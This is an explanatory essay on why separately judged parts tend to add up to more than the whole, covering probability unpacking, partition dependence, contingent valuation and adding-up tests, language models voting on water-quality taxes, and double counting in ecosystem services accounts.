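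The physicians' answers allow a rough estimate of how much support the unnamed outcomes lost. If every physician counted the other three outcomes at the same fraction of their full support, that fraction was about 0.41, and the four averages correspond to probabilities of roughly 6, 13, 33 and 48 percent, which add up to 100. But a constant fraction is a simplification, because Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found that people discount the alternatives more when the named possibility has strong support, presumably because they then see less need to consider each alternative separately.

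In the first experiment, 115 people judged how likely a student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. Only 7 people gave probabilities that added up to 1 or less. The totals were larger for courses that fit all four majors fairly well, such as statistics, than for courses that fit none of them, such as modern physics. In a murder case with five suspects, the total also rose when the evidence against all five became stronger. A briefing that makes every possible cause of a disaster more plausible could therefore inflate the total even further.

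Naming the parts of a category can raise its judged probability even when people are told that their answers must add up to 100 percent. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities, the three added diagnoses plus "none of the above", a total of 69 percent. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent to 16. An analyst who multiplied that probability by the cost of treating gastroenteritis would get about half the expected cost from the long list, and the error would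 not be visible because both sets of probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Unpacking also affected people's decisions. Medical students read about a woman with fever and headache, followed by a note that many diagnoses were possible. When the note mentioned only sinusitis, 20 percent recommended a CAT scan of the head. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32 percent did.

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, found a smaller effect in people doing a task close to their own job. Thirty-two search-and-rescue planners studied a map and estimated the probability that a missing hunter was inside or outside the marked search area. Half then gave probabilities for five ways the hunter could have got out, while the other half gave them for five segments of the search area. When they answered the original question again, the first group's probability for "outside" had risen by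 about four percentage points and the second group's had fallen by nearly three. Only 11 of the 32 planners shifted towards the hypothesis they had unpacked, and long experience did not seem to protect them. Small shifts can still matter, because planners routinely divide the search area into segments and leave everywhere else as one entry. According to Hill, failing to extend the search soon enough is the most common reason for not finding a lost person in reasonable time.

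### Lists that lower the probability

Support theory has trouble with a later set of results. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the named parts were typical of their category. Naming typical parts made no difference. Naming atypical ones lowered the judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the first description leaves nothing out. The left-hand inequality rules this out. (Rottenstreich, who had helped to extend the theory in 1997, was one of the people who found the exception.)

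In Tversky and Koehler's work, by contrast, people judged death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes more likely than death from a natural cause. The question has the same form in both cases, and the difference comes from the diseases named.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, looked more closely at why this happens. In one item, they described an eight-year-old called Sarah who loves playing with stuffed animals, and asked 162 students how likely she was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Some students saw a typical example named ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and others saw an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all items, the average judged probability was 56.2 with no example named, 57.3 with a typical example and 44.6 with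 an atypical one.

Two further groups saw the plain question after memorising a list of words that included the typical or the atypical part. Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0. Having horses in mind therefore did not lower the estimates; the drop occurred only when the question mentioned horses. It is also hard to argue that these students thought they were judging a different category, since every version stated the alternative of loving all pets. The drop varied across the items, and the analysis included only seven of them.

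This happens because people think of a category in terms of a few typical examples, so naming those examples adds little. Naming atypical examples may lead people to think of those instead of the typical ones, when they should consider both. People may also add up the support for each example when they think about frequencies or reasons, but average it when they think about resemblance. Suppose a woman's description gives support of 6 to "journalist" and 2 to "realtor". Adding gives "journalist or realtor" 8, but averaging gives it 4, less than "journalist" alone. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite other research showing that people do sometimes judge a category less likely than one of its parts.

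Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, draw a rule from this work to predict the direction of the error. Naming typical parts should barely change the judged probability. Naming atypical parts should raise it if they have more support than the examples people would otherwise think of, and lower it if they have less. Reminding people of something they had overlooked also raises it. In a mock trial, people thought "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than "not a guilty verdict", probably because few of them had thought of hung juries.

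To apply the rule, an analyst has to know what readers would have thought of unprompted, and usually doesn't. Whether the examples are similar or diverse also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found that people overall gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse. For instance, participants judged an Italian businessman more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The pairs of cities were matched for typicality and support.

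Describing an event in more detail can also make it seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking often had this effect, especially when the details already came easily to mind. A longer description is harder to process, and people seem to treat the extra effort as a sign that the event is improbable. A similar effect occurs when people are given the probabilities. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024), participants judged an outcome less likely when its probability was split into several figures than when it was given as one. The effect was strong among those who did not mention the total when explaining their answers, and absent among those who did.

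The left-hand half of the inequality, about a list judged in a single question, is therefore less reliable than the right-hand half. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted the effect three times and found it twice. The right-hand half, combined with the packing of rivals, predicts the excess from separate questions, which appears in physicians, students and planners. In *Medicine in words and numbers* (2007), totals passed 100 percent in all three cases with several diagnoses, whether participants answered in words or numbers, and the excess was larger with the longer list. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), however, found pairs of complementary judgments that summed to less than 1. An analyst who adds up separate answers should still expect the total to be too high. When a single question names a few examples, the answer may be too high or too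 low, depending on the examples.

### The pull towards equal probabilities

Another line of research relies on the number of listed events instead of their support. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by assigning a probability of 1/n to each of n listed events and then adjust too little, as in the equal-shares account of weights. This starting point is called the ignorance prior, and the resulting dependence of judged probabilities on how the possibilities are divided is called partition dependence.

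In five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen also reconsidered an older finding about fault trees, diagrams that list the ways a system can fail. When a tree omits some branches, people do not move enough probability to "all other problems". The usual explanation was that people forget what the tree leaves out. Fox and Clemen argue that neither forgetting, nor vague categories, nor guesses about what the experimenter wants can fully explain partition dependence.

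A question can suggest categories without listing them. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) varied only the wording of a question. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day of the coming week suggests two possibilities, so the ignorance prior is 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, so the prior is 1/7. Judgments leaned towards whichever prior the wording suggested.

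A yes-or-no wording can also lower an event's judged probability. When the event was that the warmest day would fall on a weekday, thinking in terms of seven days gives a prior of 5/7, or 0.71, and the average answer was 0.72. Thinking in terms of yes or no gives a prior of 0.50, and the average answer was 0.61. In another experiment, people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company's share price rose by more than that of any other stock in the 30-stock Dow Jones index. The bet is worth $25 on average at a probability of 1/2, and $1.67 at 1/30. Twenty-three percent took the bet under the yes-or-no wording, compared with 11 percent under the wording that drew attention to the 30 stocks.

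In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated these studies with 603 Americans. They found partition dependence in most of the scenarios, but no consistent support for it in the bet or in one of the probability questions, which was also about share prices. Espinosa (2025) notes in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that seven of the eleven effects were in the same direction as the originals but smaller, and that two did not differ from zero. The effect looks real but weaker than the first studies suggested, and there is little evidence that it changes decisions.

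Counting entries makes the direction of the error easier to predict, because the side with more entries gains. It also fits part of the abdominal pain case surprisingly well. Equal shares would give gastroenteritis 33 percent on the list of three and 17 percent on the list of six, and the doctors gave it 31 and 16. But if their answers added up as instructed, ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19 percent to 15, so equal shares cannot fully explain the doctors' answers.

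The heart patient is a harder test. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) describes a model in which people estimate a probability by imagining N cases and counting how often the event occurs. They then temper the count as if they had seen another 2α cases, split evenly between yes and no. Every answer therefore moves some way towards 1/2. When M possibilities cover everything that can happen and people judge each one separately, the answers exceed 1 in total by

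(M − 2) × α / (N + 2α)

The excess over 100 percent is zero for two possibilities and grows with each further one, which fits the totals of 99 percent for two and 164 percent for four. But to get 164 percent from four possibilities, α/(N + 2α) has to be 0.32. The model assigns that same probability to an impossible event, so no average judgment could be below 32 percent. The physicians' averages for the two worst outcomes were 14 and 26 percent. A fixed pull towards 1/2 therefore fails in this case, whereas discounting the unnamed outcomes gives sensible numbers.

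### Naming the parts of a loss

Naming the parts of a category can change how good or bad people judge it to be, as well as how likely. Van Boven and Epley (2003) extended the idea to judgments of value in *The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments*, which included an experiment on the penalty for an oil refinery. *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making* (2021) cites their work as showing that people judge the consequences of an event to be more severe when the description names them. It also reports that a day seems longer to people who have read specific plans for its different hours. A description that changes how long a delay seems can also change how heavily people discount a future benefit, and so whether they prefer a smaller reward now or a larger one later.

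Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai report that the rule about typical and atypical parts has also held for estimates of how long a task will take and how much someone will spend. People might therefore give a lower estimate for a budget heading that names a few odd, cheap items than for the heading alone. An article for trial lawyers on JD Supra applies unpacking to non-economic damages, which cover harms such as pain. According to the article, people give more to the parts of a category when they consider them separately than they give to the category as a whole. The article is trade advice, which is weaker evidence than the experiments on probability.

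An error in value is harder to catch than an error in probability. Four prognoses that sum to 164 percent are plainly wrong, because one of the four must happen and the total has to be 100. No such figure exists for the severity of a flood. If people rate the damage at £20 million under one description and £24 million under another, the two numbers disagree, but neither breaks a rule on its own. The longer description may even have produced the better estimate, if it reminded someone of the school by the river. (People who state what they would pay for each part separately give totals that raise further problems of their own.)

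### The expected cost of a flood

Suppose the town's river restoration is worth £5 million after every cost except the risk that the altered river floods the lower town, which would do £20 million of damage. The town asks an engineer how likely the flood is. The support values below are invented. They obey both inequalities except in the last row, which follows the results for atypical parts.

| What the engineer judges | Judged probability | Expected cost | Net value of the scheme |
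|---|---|---|---|
| "The river floods the town" | 0.20 | £4.0m | +£1.0m |
| One question naming fallen trees, a burst embankment "or any other cause" | 0.27 | £5.5m | −£0.5m |
| Three separate questions, with the answers added | 0.43 | £8.5m | −£3.5m |
| One question naming an earthquake, sabotage "or any other cause" | 0.11 | £2.2m | +£2.8m |

In the first row, the flood has support of 2 against 8 for no flood. Naming two likely causes raises the support for a flood to 3, so its judged likelihood is 3/11, or 0.27. In the third row, the engineer judges each cause by itself, counting only the first thing to go wrong so that the causes do not overlap. Fallen trees and the embankment get support of 1.5 each, and other causes get 1. If the engineer compares each cause with a dry town, which has its usual support of 8, the judged likelihoods are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.11. In the last row, far-fetched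 causes replace the likely ones, and support for a flood falls to 1.

The scheme passes in the first and last rows and fails in the other two, although the river and the engineer are the same in all four. The town could notice an error in the third row, because the engineer would also put the chance of no flood at 0.80, and 0.80 plus 0.43 is 1.23. But scaling the probabilities down to sum to 1 does not remove the effect. The probability of a flood becomes 0.35, its expected cost is £7.0 million, and the scheme still fails.

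Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. The town could do this by also naming ways the river might stay within its banks. If that raised the support for no flood from 8 to 12, the second row would return to 3/15, or 0.20. The two effects may not cancel exactly outside this invented example, and past floods on similar rivers would be a better guide than either description.

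Errors in the probability and the damage multiply. If the question in the second row also lists the homes, shops and school that would flood, and the engineer's estimate of the damage rises from £20 million to £24 million, the expected cost is £6.5 million. The expected cost of the same flood has risen by 64 percent because the probability rose by 36 percent and the damage by 20 percent.

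## Why separately valued parts add up to more than the whole

Unlike the physicians' four prognoses, prices do not have to add up to a fixed total. A household that would pay £100 for either of two things can sensibly refuse to pay £200 for both. An analyst who prices the two separately and adds the answers then overstates the value of the package, even though each answer was correct.

### Two lakes

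Suppose a household wants to swim in a lake, but both lakes nearby are polluted. Its willingness to pay, meaning the most money it would give up for a good, is £100 to have either lake cleaned on its own. It would pay £130 to have both cleaned, because one clean lake gives it somewhere to swim and the second adds only some variety. Valuing each lake separately and adding the results gives £200, which is £70 too much.

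The lakes are substitutes, so having one lowers the value of the other. But the sum can be too high even for goods that do not replace each other, because every payment leaves less money for the next. Suppose a second household has £1,000 to spend and would give up a tenth of whatever it has left for each of two unrelated projects. It would pay £100 for either project alone. After paying for the first, it would have £900 left, so it would pay £90 for the second and £190 for the pair. The separate answers add up to £200 because the household gives each one as if it still had the full £1,000.

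Economists call these the substitution effect and the income effect. In theory, one step takes care of both, which is to value the second good as if the household already had the first and had paid for it:

value of A and B = value of A + value of B, given that A is provided and paid for

That gives £100 + £30 for the lakes and £100 + £90 for the projects. The rule works for any number of parts in any order, but the order determines how much of the total is assigned to each part. Whichever lake comes first is valued at £100, and the other at £30. The total is sound, but a table listing one lake at £100 and the other at £30 would mislead anyone who used it to choose which to clean first.

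Separately valued parts can also add up to less than the whole. A footpath to a lake is worth more when the lake is clean, so valuing the path and the cleanup separately may give too low a total.

The title of Hoehn and Randall's paper, *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test* (1989, reprinted in 1999), states the consequence for governments. If cleaning either of two lakes costs £70 per household and is worth £100 on its own, each project passes the test. Cleaning both costs £140 but is worth only £130, so an agency that tests each project as if it were the only one will approve both and leave each household £10 worse off.

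### What people say they would pay

Most of the evidence on people comes from contingent valuation, the use of surveys to ask what people would pay for goods that have no market price, such as clean rivers. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, asked three groups about nested goods in a short telephone survey. One group gave a figure for environmental services as a whole and then said how much of it was for disaster preparedness, and how much of that for rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third heard only about rescue equipment and personnel. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reprints the average answers:

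| | Environmental services | Disaster preparedness | Rescue equipment and personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | $136 | $29 | $14 |
| Second group | – | $152 | $75 |
| Third group | – | – | $123 |

People valued the same rescue equipment at $14, $75 or $123, depending on how many larger goods they were asked about first. This is called the embedding effect. The groups' first answers were also surprisingly close together, although Kahneman and Knetsch meant each good to contain the next. If rescue equipment alone is worth $123 and all of disaster preparedness is worth $152, everything else in disaster preparedness adds only $29.

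Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. On that view, each question gives people another chance to pay for that satisfaction, whatever the good, and the sum mostly reflects how many questions the analyst asked. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments on embedding, insensitivity to numbers, and pairs of goods for which people would pay less than the sum of their separate values. The results generally contradicted the moral-satisfaction account and went against the idea that people set aside a fixed budget for certain goods. Baron and Greene favoured an explanation based on prominence, the tendency of one salient feature to dominate a judgment.

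Private goods such as restaurant meals make a cleaner test because buying them doesn't make people feel virtuous. Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) used vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal and a procedure in which people did best by revealing what a voucher was worth to them. The values people placed on the parts consistently added up to more than the value they placed on the whole meal. Bateman and colleagues say the traditional explanations would not have predicted this. The result also rules out the objection that people exaggerate only when they aren't spending real money on a real product.

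### Telling substitution from error

Carson, defending contingent valuation, points out that economic theory predicts much of what critics call an anomaly. If the goods are substitutes and people want more of them as they get richer, rescue equipment should be worth less to someone who has just paid for two larger programmes. The fall from $123 to $14 therefore cannot show that anyone made a mistake, though theory doesn't predict its size.

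A scope test avoids this problem by asking separate groups about a larger good and a smaller good inside it, with each group hearing about its good first. The larger good should be worth at least as much. Neither substitution nor a tight budget can explain why a household would pay more for one lake than for both. But survey researchers have to make sure respondents understand that the larger good includes the smaller one. Carson doubts that the first group in the telephone survey understood "environmental services" to include the disaster preparedness described at length to the second. In another of his examples, one group is asked about paying to save a habitat for five endangered species, and another about paying to save it for two of them. The second group may well assume that the habitat will protect all five anyway and give the same answer as the first.

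Small samples can also hide a real difference. A study of three American wilderness areas found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect them, but its test ignored the order of their sizes. When Carson and a colleague included acreage in the calculation, they found that people would pay more for larger areas. In the same data, people valued one area with about a tenth of the total acreage at $29 and all 57 areas together at $79. They clearly valued the whole more than the one area, but ten areas valued like the first would total $285.

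A scope test is a weak guide to sums because it checks only the direction of a difference, not its size. A household that would pay £100 for one lake and £101 for two would pass. In an extreme case, an Exxon-sponsored survey in Atlanta shopping malls asked what people would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Carson has little respect for the survey but concedes that it probably counts as evidence of insensitivity. An analyst who divided the 200,000 birds into a hundred batches of 2,000 and priced each batch separately would get a total of about $8,000 per respondent, compared with $88 when all the birds are valued together. When answers barely change with quantity, the total is roughly proportional to the number of entries on the list.

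### The adding-up test

Diamond's *Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys* (1993) describes a stricter test, which the version published in 1996 sketches for a polluted river basin in Montana. One group prices a partial cleanup and another prices a complete one. A third group learns that the government has already committed to the partial cleanup, with its costs covered as described, and prices the rest of the cleanup. The first and third groups' average values should add up almost exactly to the second group's, because the third group has already taken account of substitution and the money spent. Diamond and Hausman, in *Contingent Valuation* (1994), knew of no survey that had passed such tests. Carson counted more than 30 scope tests on independent samples, which are a weaker kind of test, but he argues that tests of magnitude depend on strong extra assumptions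 about preferences.

In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) were the first to run the test on incremental parts with current methods for encouraging truthful answers. They adapted an expensive survey about an Oklahoma river and lake damaged by poultry litter. The full programme was a chemical treatment that would restore the river in about 10 years instead of 50 and the lake in about 20 instead of 60. They divided this into four increments by changing the years in the text. For example, people asked about one increment read that the river would recover in 10 years anyway and that treatment would restore the lake in 50 years instead of 60.

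The four increments added up to about three times the value of the full programme. The full programme's value did not differ significantly from that of the first or fourth increment alone. Desvousges and colleagues conclude that either the survey did not get truthful answers or people's preferences do not follow standard economic theory.

Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, objects that the respondents never paid for the earlier increments. The survey described a river that would recover naturally after a ban on spreading litter, at no cost to them. A proper test would describe an earlier programme and its price before asking about the next. Whitehead expects respondents to find this hard to follow. Whitehead argues that, without that description, theory predicts that the parts will exceed the whole, so the result supports the method.

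Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020), in *Reply to Whitehead*, argue that people knew what would already be in place, so their answers included any substitution. That seems right, because someone told that the river will recover in ten years can take this into account no matter who pays for the recovery. The answers leave out only the income effect, which Desvousges and colleagues calculated was too small to matter.

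Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If a household with an income of £50,000 would pay £100 for one project and the same share of its remaining money for the next, it would pay £99.80 for the second. For four equal increments to add up to three times the whole under this rule, each would have to take about 75 percent of the money left. Whitehead suggests that people may have a separate and much smaller budget for the environment, which could make the effect large. Desvousges and colleagues reply that such a budget conflicts with the theory used to interpret willingness to pay. People may still keep such budgets, but then their answers reflect the budget more than the value of the lake.

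Whitehead also proposed a one-sided test, in which a sum larger than the whole never counts against the survey. Desvousges and colleagues point out that every survey whose answers respond too little to scope would pass this test. The test therefore cannot distinguish substitution from error.

The remaining disagreement is about statistics. Whitehead added up the medians for the parts, but the sum of the medians can differ from the median of the sums, a problem that averages don't have. Suppose three households value one part at £90, £0 and £0 and another at £0, £90 and £0. Both medians are zero, but the households' totals are £90, £90 and £0, so the median of the sums is £90. In one of Whitehead's models, the medians added up to $359, while Desvousges and colleagues put the median of the sums at $4,904, about 24 times the median for the whole.

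In another check, the parts came to $1,079 and the whole to $445. Whitehead called these results consistent because their confidence intervals overlapped, although a direct test found a significant difference. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) admits this mistake but calculates new intervals. The interval for the whole is so wide that it includes the sum of the parts, which means the survey measured the whole too imprecisely to show whether the parts add up to it.

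Large damages claims depended on the answer. Whitehead reports that BP funded Desvousges and colleagues to discredit contingent valuation after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and that he himself consulted for the State of Florida on damages from the same spill. The restaurant vouchers help somewhat because they point to an excess that substitution and income do not explain, in a setting where neither an oil company nor a state government was involved.

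### Six models advise a household

Scope tests suit language models because an analyst can put the same question to a model hundreds of times in separate conversations. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Kling had also worked on the original survey of people. Each model acted as an adviser to a household of four and voted yes or no on a policy with a stated annual tax for five years. Because the models were acting as advisers, recommending that the household pay less for more is an error, whereas a person who answered that way may be confused or tired.

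The survey grades water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. One policy improves every area by one level. A second raises every area worse than Level 2 to Level 2, and a third raises every area worse than Level 3 to Level 3, so the second achieves everything the third does and more. Each policy applies to the household's own watershed, a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or the full study region, which contains the home and is roughly 25 times larger than the watershed. Alexander and Kling had each model vote on these nine scenarios ten times at every combination of ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes, for 16,200 votes in all. They defined willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

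These tests only work if a model's votes respond to the price. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, which covered the two watersheds at an income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at that tax. The other tests are uninformative for these two models, because voting yes to nearly everything doesn't show which outcomes a model values more. The votes of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra fell to 0 and 8 percent yes at the top tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price for the distant watershed but approved almost any tax for the household's own. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so a tendency to agree, or to choose the last option, could explain some of the votes that barely changed with the price.

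The values for nested policies were almost always consistent. The Level 2 policy contains the Level 3 policy, so it should be worth at least as much, and it was in every case but one. The exception was Haiku at the lowest income, where the difference was within the noise. A watershed away from home was worth less than the local one in all 33 comparisons that could be scored.

The older models, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, valued a policy covering the full region below the same policy in the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. For a household with an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued the Level 3 policy at about $1,620 a year in the household's own watershed and $919 in the whole region. Substitution cannot account for this, since the larger policy includes the smaller one. In a second analysis, which fitted a curve to the votes, only Sonnet 4.5's failure at $35,000 was statistically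 significant. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every regional comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

A model that passes these tests may still give separate prices that don't add up, because the tests check only direction. The fitted values at an income of $75,000 allow a rough check of the sums. The fourth column in the table below is the regional value minus the local one, which Alexander and Kling do not calculate. All figures are dollars per year. Terra's values for the Level 2 policy are missing because both lie above the highest tax in the survey.

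| Policy and judge | Local watershed | Full region | Added by the rest of the region | Distant watershed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level better, Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 1,463 | 308 | 462 |
| One level better, Terra | 1,623 | 2,066 | 443 | 925 |
| One level better, people | 316 | 300 | −16 | 165 |
| At least Level 2, Sonnet 5 | 1,808 | 1,753 | −55 | 651 |
| At least Level 2, people | 492 | 463 | −29 | 225 |
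| At least Level 3, Sonnet 5 | 1,220 | 1,058 | −162 | 485 |
| At least Level 3, Terra | 1,184 | 1,747 | 563 | 541 |
| At least Level 3, people | 217 | 207 | −10 | 95 |

In seven of the eight rows, the rest of the region, which is about 24 times the size of the home watershed, adds less value than a single distant watershed has by itself. If that watershed is typical of the others in the region, valuing watersheds one at a time and adding the results would give far too high a total. The negative numbers are all small enough to be sampling error, and so is the gap between $308 and $462 for Sonnet 5. The human gaps are too large to be sampling error. The models' figures are also less certain because Alexander and Kling ran the watershed and regional questions a week apart, and both newer models had undated names that could have pointed to different versions.

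Some of the human evidence suggests that the pattern is not explained by substitution, in which one clean watershed near home is most of what a household wants. Keiser, Kling and colleagues, in *Valuing Water Quality Improvements in Midwestern Ecosystems*, surveyed 2,000 households, who would pay about $150 a year for a one-level improvement in a small home watershed and over $315 for a larger one. In an experiment on the survey's method, people who read a script designed to reduce untruthful answers gave values that varied plausibly with the size of the area, while the values from people who did not read it showed no effect of size. If people valued only the water near home, reading the script should not have made their answers depend on size.

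### Coherent prices can still be wrong

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every direction test but gave values about four and six times the human averages. Human answers aren't a standard of correctness, and the newer models may have had good reasons for their higher values, but the tests don't show that they did. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance. Suppose the rule is 2 percent of income for any policy that covers the household's home and 1 percent for any other policy. This rule passes the tests for distance, income and region. At an income of $75,000, it gives $1,500 for a policy that covers the home, whether the policy covers one watershed or 25. Valuing the 25 watersheds separately with the same rule gives a total of $19,500, about a quarter of the household's income.

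The models' answers also changed with the form of the question. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes to $3,000 every time at a lower income. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Income also affected the answers. Between $35,000 and $75,000, a 10 percent rise in income raised the newer models' values by 10 to 22 percent, whereas studies of people usually find a rise well below 10 percent. If an analyst asks about some parts of a package in one format and other parts in another, the total will reflect the differences between formats as well as the values of the parts.

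Prices inferred from choices have a different problem, which is that adding them up doesn't account for features that might replace each other. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms for a user and calculated what each feature was worth. The values were generally higher than a human reference, and they rose when the prompt described a business traveller and fell when it described a student on a budget. The calculation gives each feature one fixed value and adds these values up. Access to the hotel club includes evening cocktails, and the better minibar adds wine and beer. A guest with club access may care little about the better minibar, but the formula adds the full price of both.

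## Counting a good and the things that produce it

A farmer sells wheat to a miller for £1. The miller sells the flour to a baker for £2, and the baker sells the bread to a household for £3. The three sales add up to £6, but the household ends up with only £3 worth of bread. The price of the flour includes the wheat, and the price of the bread includes the wheat and the milling. Adding all three prices therefore counts the wheat three times and the milling twice.

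Statisticians avoid double counting when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. They can count only the final product, the £3 loaf, or they can count what each stage adds, which is £1 for the wheat, £1 for the milling and £1 for the baking. *What Are Ecosystem Services?* (Boyd and Banzhaf, 2006) uses the example of food to explain that the two methods are equivalent. A list can therefore include all three stages, as long as each is credited only with what it adds and not with everything it leads to.

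The bread is the final outcome here, and the wheat and flour are intermediate outcomes, which matter because they help produce it. The flour in a loaf has no additional value to someone who has paid for the loaf, whereas the second lake still added some value.

In a market, an analyst can tell ingredients from final products by looking at who buys them. Nobody buys or sells most of what a river does for a town, so someone has to decide which effects are final. Environmental economists have argued for about twenty years about how to do this.

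### Nature's final products

People often describe ecosystem services loosely as the benefits of nature. Boyd and Banzhaf wanted a definition strict enough for an environmental account comparable to GDP. The published version of their paper, *What are ecosystem services?* (2007), defines final ecosystem services as "components of nature, directly enjoyed, consumed, or used to yield human well-being".

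This excludes anything that helps people only by way of something else, because its value is already in the thing it helps to produce. GDP likewise includes the value of a car but doesn't add the value of the steel in it. Processes are also excluded, because they are not components. Nutrient cycling, for example, helps to keep fish alive, so an account that includes the fish should not add a value for the cycling. Boyd and Banzhaf stress that an excluded process can still be valuable.

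Benefits are also excluded if people produce them by combining nature with their own work and equipment. For recreational angling, the final services are the water body, the natural surroundings the angler can see, and the target fish population. The food web that feeds the fish is intermediate. The catch is excluded because it also depends on the angler's skill, time and tackle. If anglers bought better tackle and landed more fish from the same river, an account based on the catch would wrongly record an improvement in nature.

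The same component can be final for one purpose and intermediate for another. A lake's chemical quality is intermediate for anglers, who benefit from it through the fish, but final for a household deciding whether to boil its water or drill a well. Similarly, GDP includes apples that shops sell to households, but when a factory makes apples into applesauce, GDP includes only the sauce.

Whether a product counts as final also depends on the account. In commercial fishing, the fish population is nature's last contribution, but the final product in GDP is the fish a household buys. Suppose the household pays £10, of which £7 covers the boat, fuel and labour and £3 is the sea's contribution. An index of nature's contributions should record £3, and GDP should record £10. Adding the two gives £13 and counts the £3 twice, even though each figure is correct in its own account.

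### Categories that do not add up

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a 2005 study by more than 1,300 scientists, defined ecosystem services more broadly, as the benefits people obtain from ecosystems. It sorted them into supporting, regulating, provisioning and cultural services. Fisher, Turner and Morling (2009), in *Defining and classifying ecosystem services for decision making*, think these headings suit one of the study's main aims, explaining to the public why ecosystems matter, but not cost-benefit analysis.

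Their example is a decision about whether to convert a wetland to another use. An analyst who follows the headings might separately value nutrient cycling (supporting), water flow regulation (regulating) and recreation (cultural). But nutrient cycling and flow regulation both help provide usable water, and people use that water for recreation. The double counting is easy to miss because the three entries come from different headings.

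For valuation, Fisher and colleagues prefer to divide the list into intermediate services, final services and benefits, and to put values only on the benefits. Unlike Boyd and Banzhaf, they call nutrient cycling a service, as long as someone benefits from it, however indirectly. They also call pollination a service, and the resulting almonds that people eat a benefit. Researchers in Costa Rica estimated the value of wild pollinators from the extra coffee that nearby farms produced. This method is sound, but a total that includes the extra coffee should not also include the pollinators.

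One service can also lead to several benefits. A steady river flow can provide recreation, irrigation water and hydroelectric power. All three belong in the total because none of them produces the others. Outcomes should therefore not be removed just because they share a cause.

Costanza (2008), in *Ecosystem services*, objects to an earlier paper by Wallace, who had complained that existing classifications mix ends and means. The letter also mentions Boyd and Banzhaf. Costanza argues that all ecosystem services are means to human well-being, and that his opponents are trying to distinguish intermediate services from final ones. He accepts that adding the two kinds together would be double counting in some sums, but he still counts intermediate services as services and sees no need for a single classification that serves every purpose.

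His example is car tyres. Drivers buy some tyres directly, and car makers buy identical ones to put on new cars. Suppose a factory makes 100 tyres at £50 each and sells 20 to drivers and 80 to a car maker. The price of the new cars already includes the 80 tyres, so adding all 100 to the value of the cars counts £4,000 twice. Removing tyres from the list would leave out the £1,000 that drivers spent on replacements. The right entry is "tyres sold to drivers", a category that depends on the buyer, since the tyres are identical.

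Costanza disagrees with Boyd and Banzhaf mainly about what to call a service, which makes little difference to a total. His more important objection is that people do not notice many of the benefits they get from ecosystems, and that even experts find it hard to trace how a wetland affects flooding. A list that includes only what people recognise as valuable may miss such benefits. A list of final outcomes can largely avoid this problem, because householders only have to say what a drier house is worth to them, while scientists estimate how much the wetland contributes to it.

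### Asking each beneficiary

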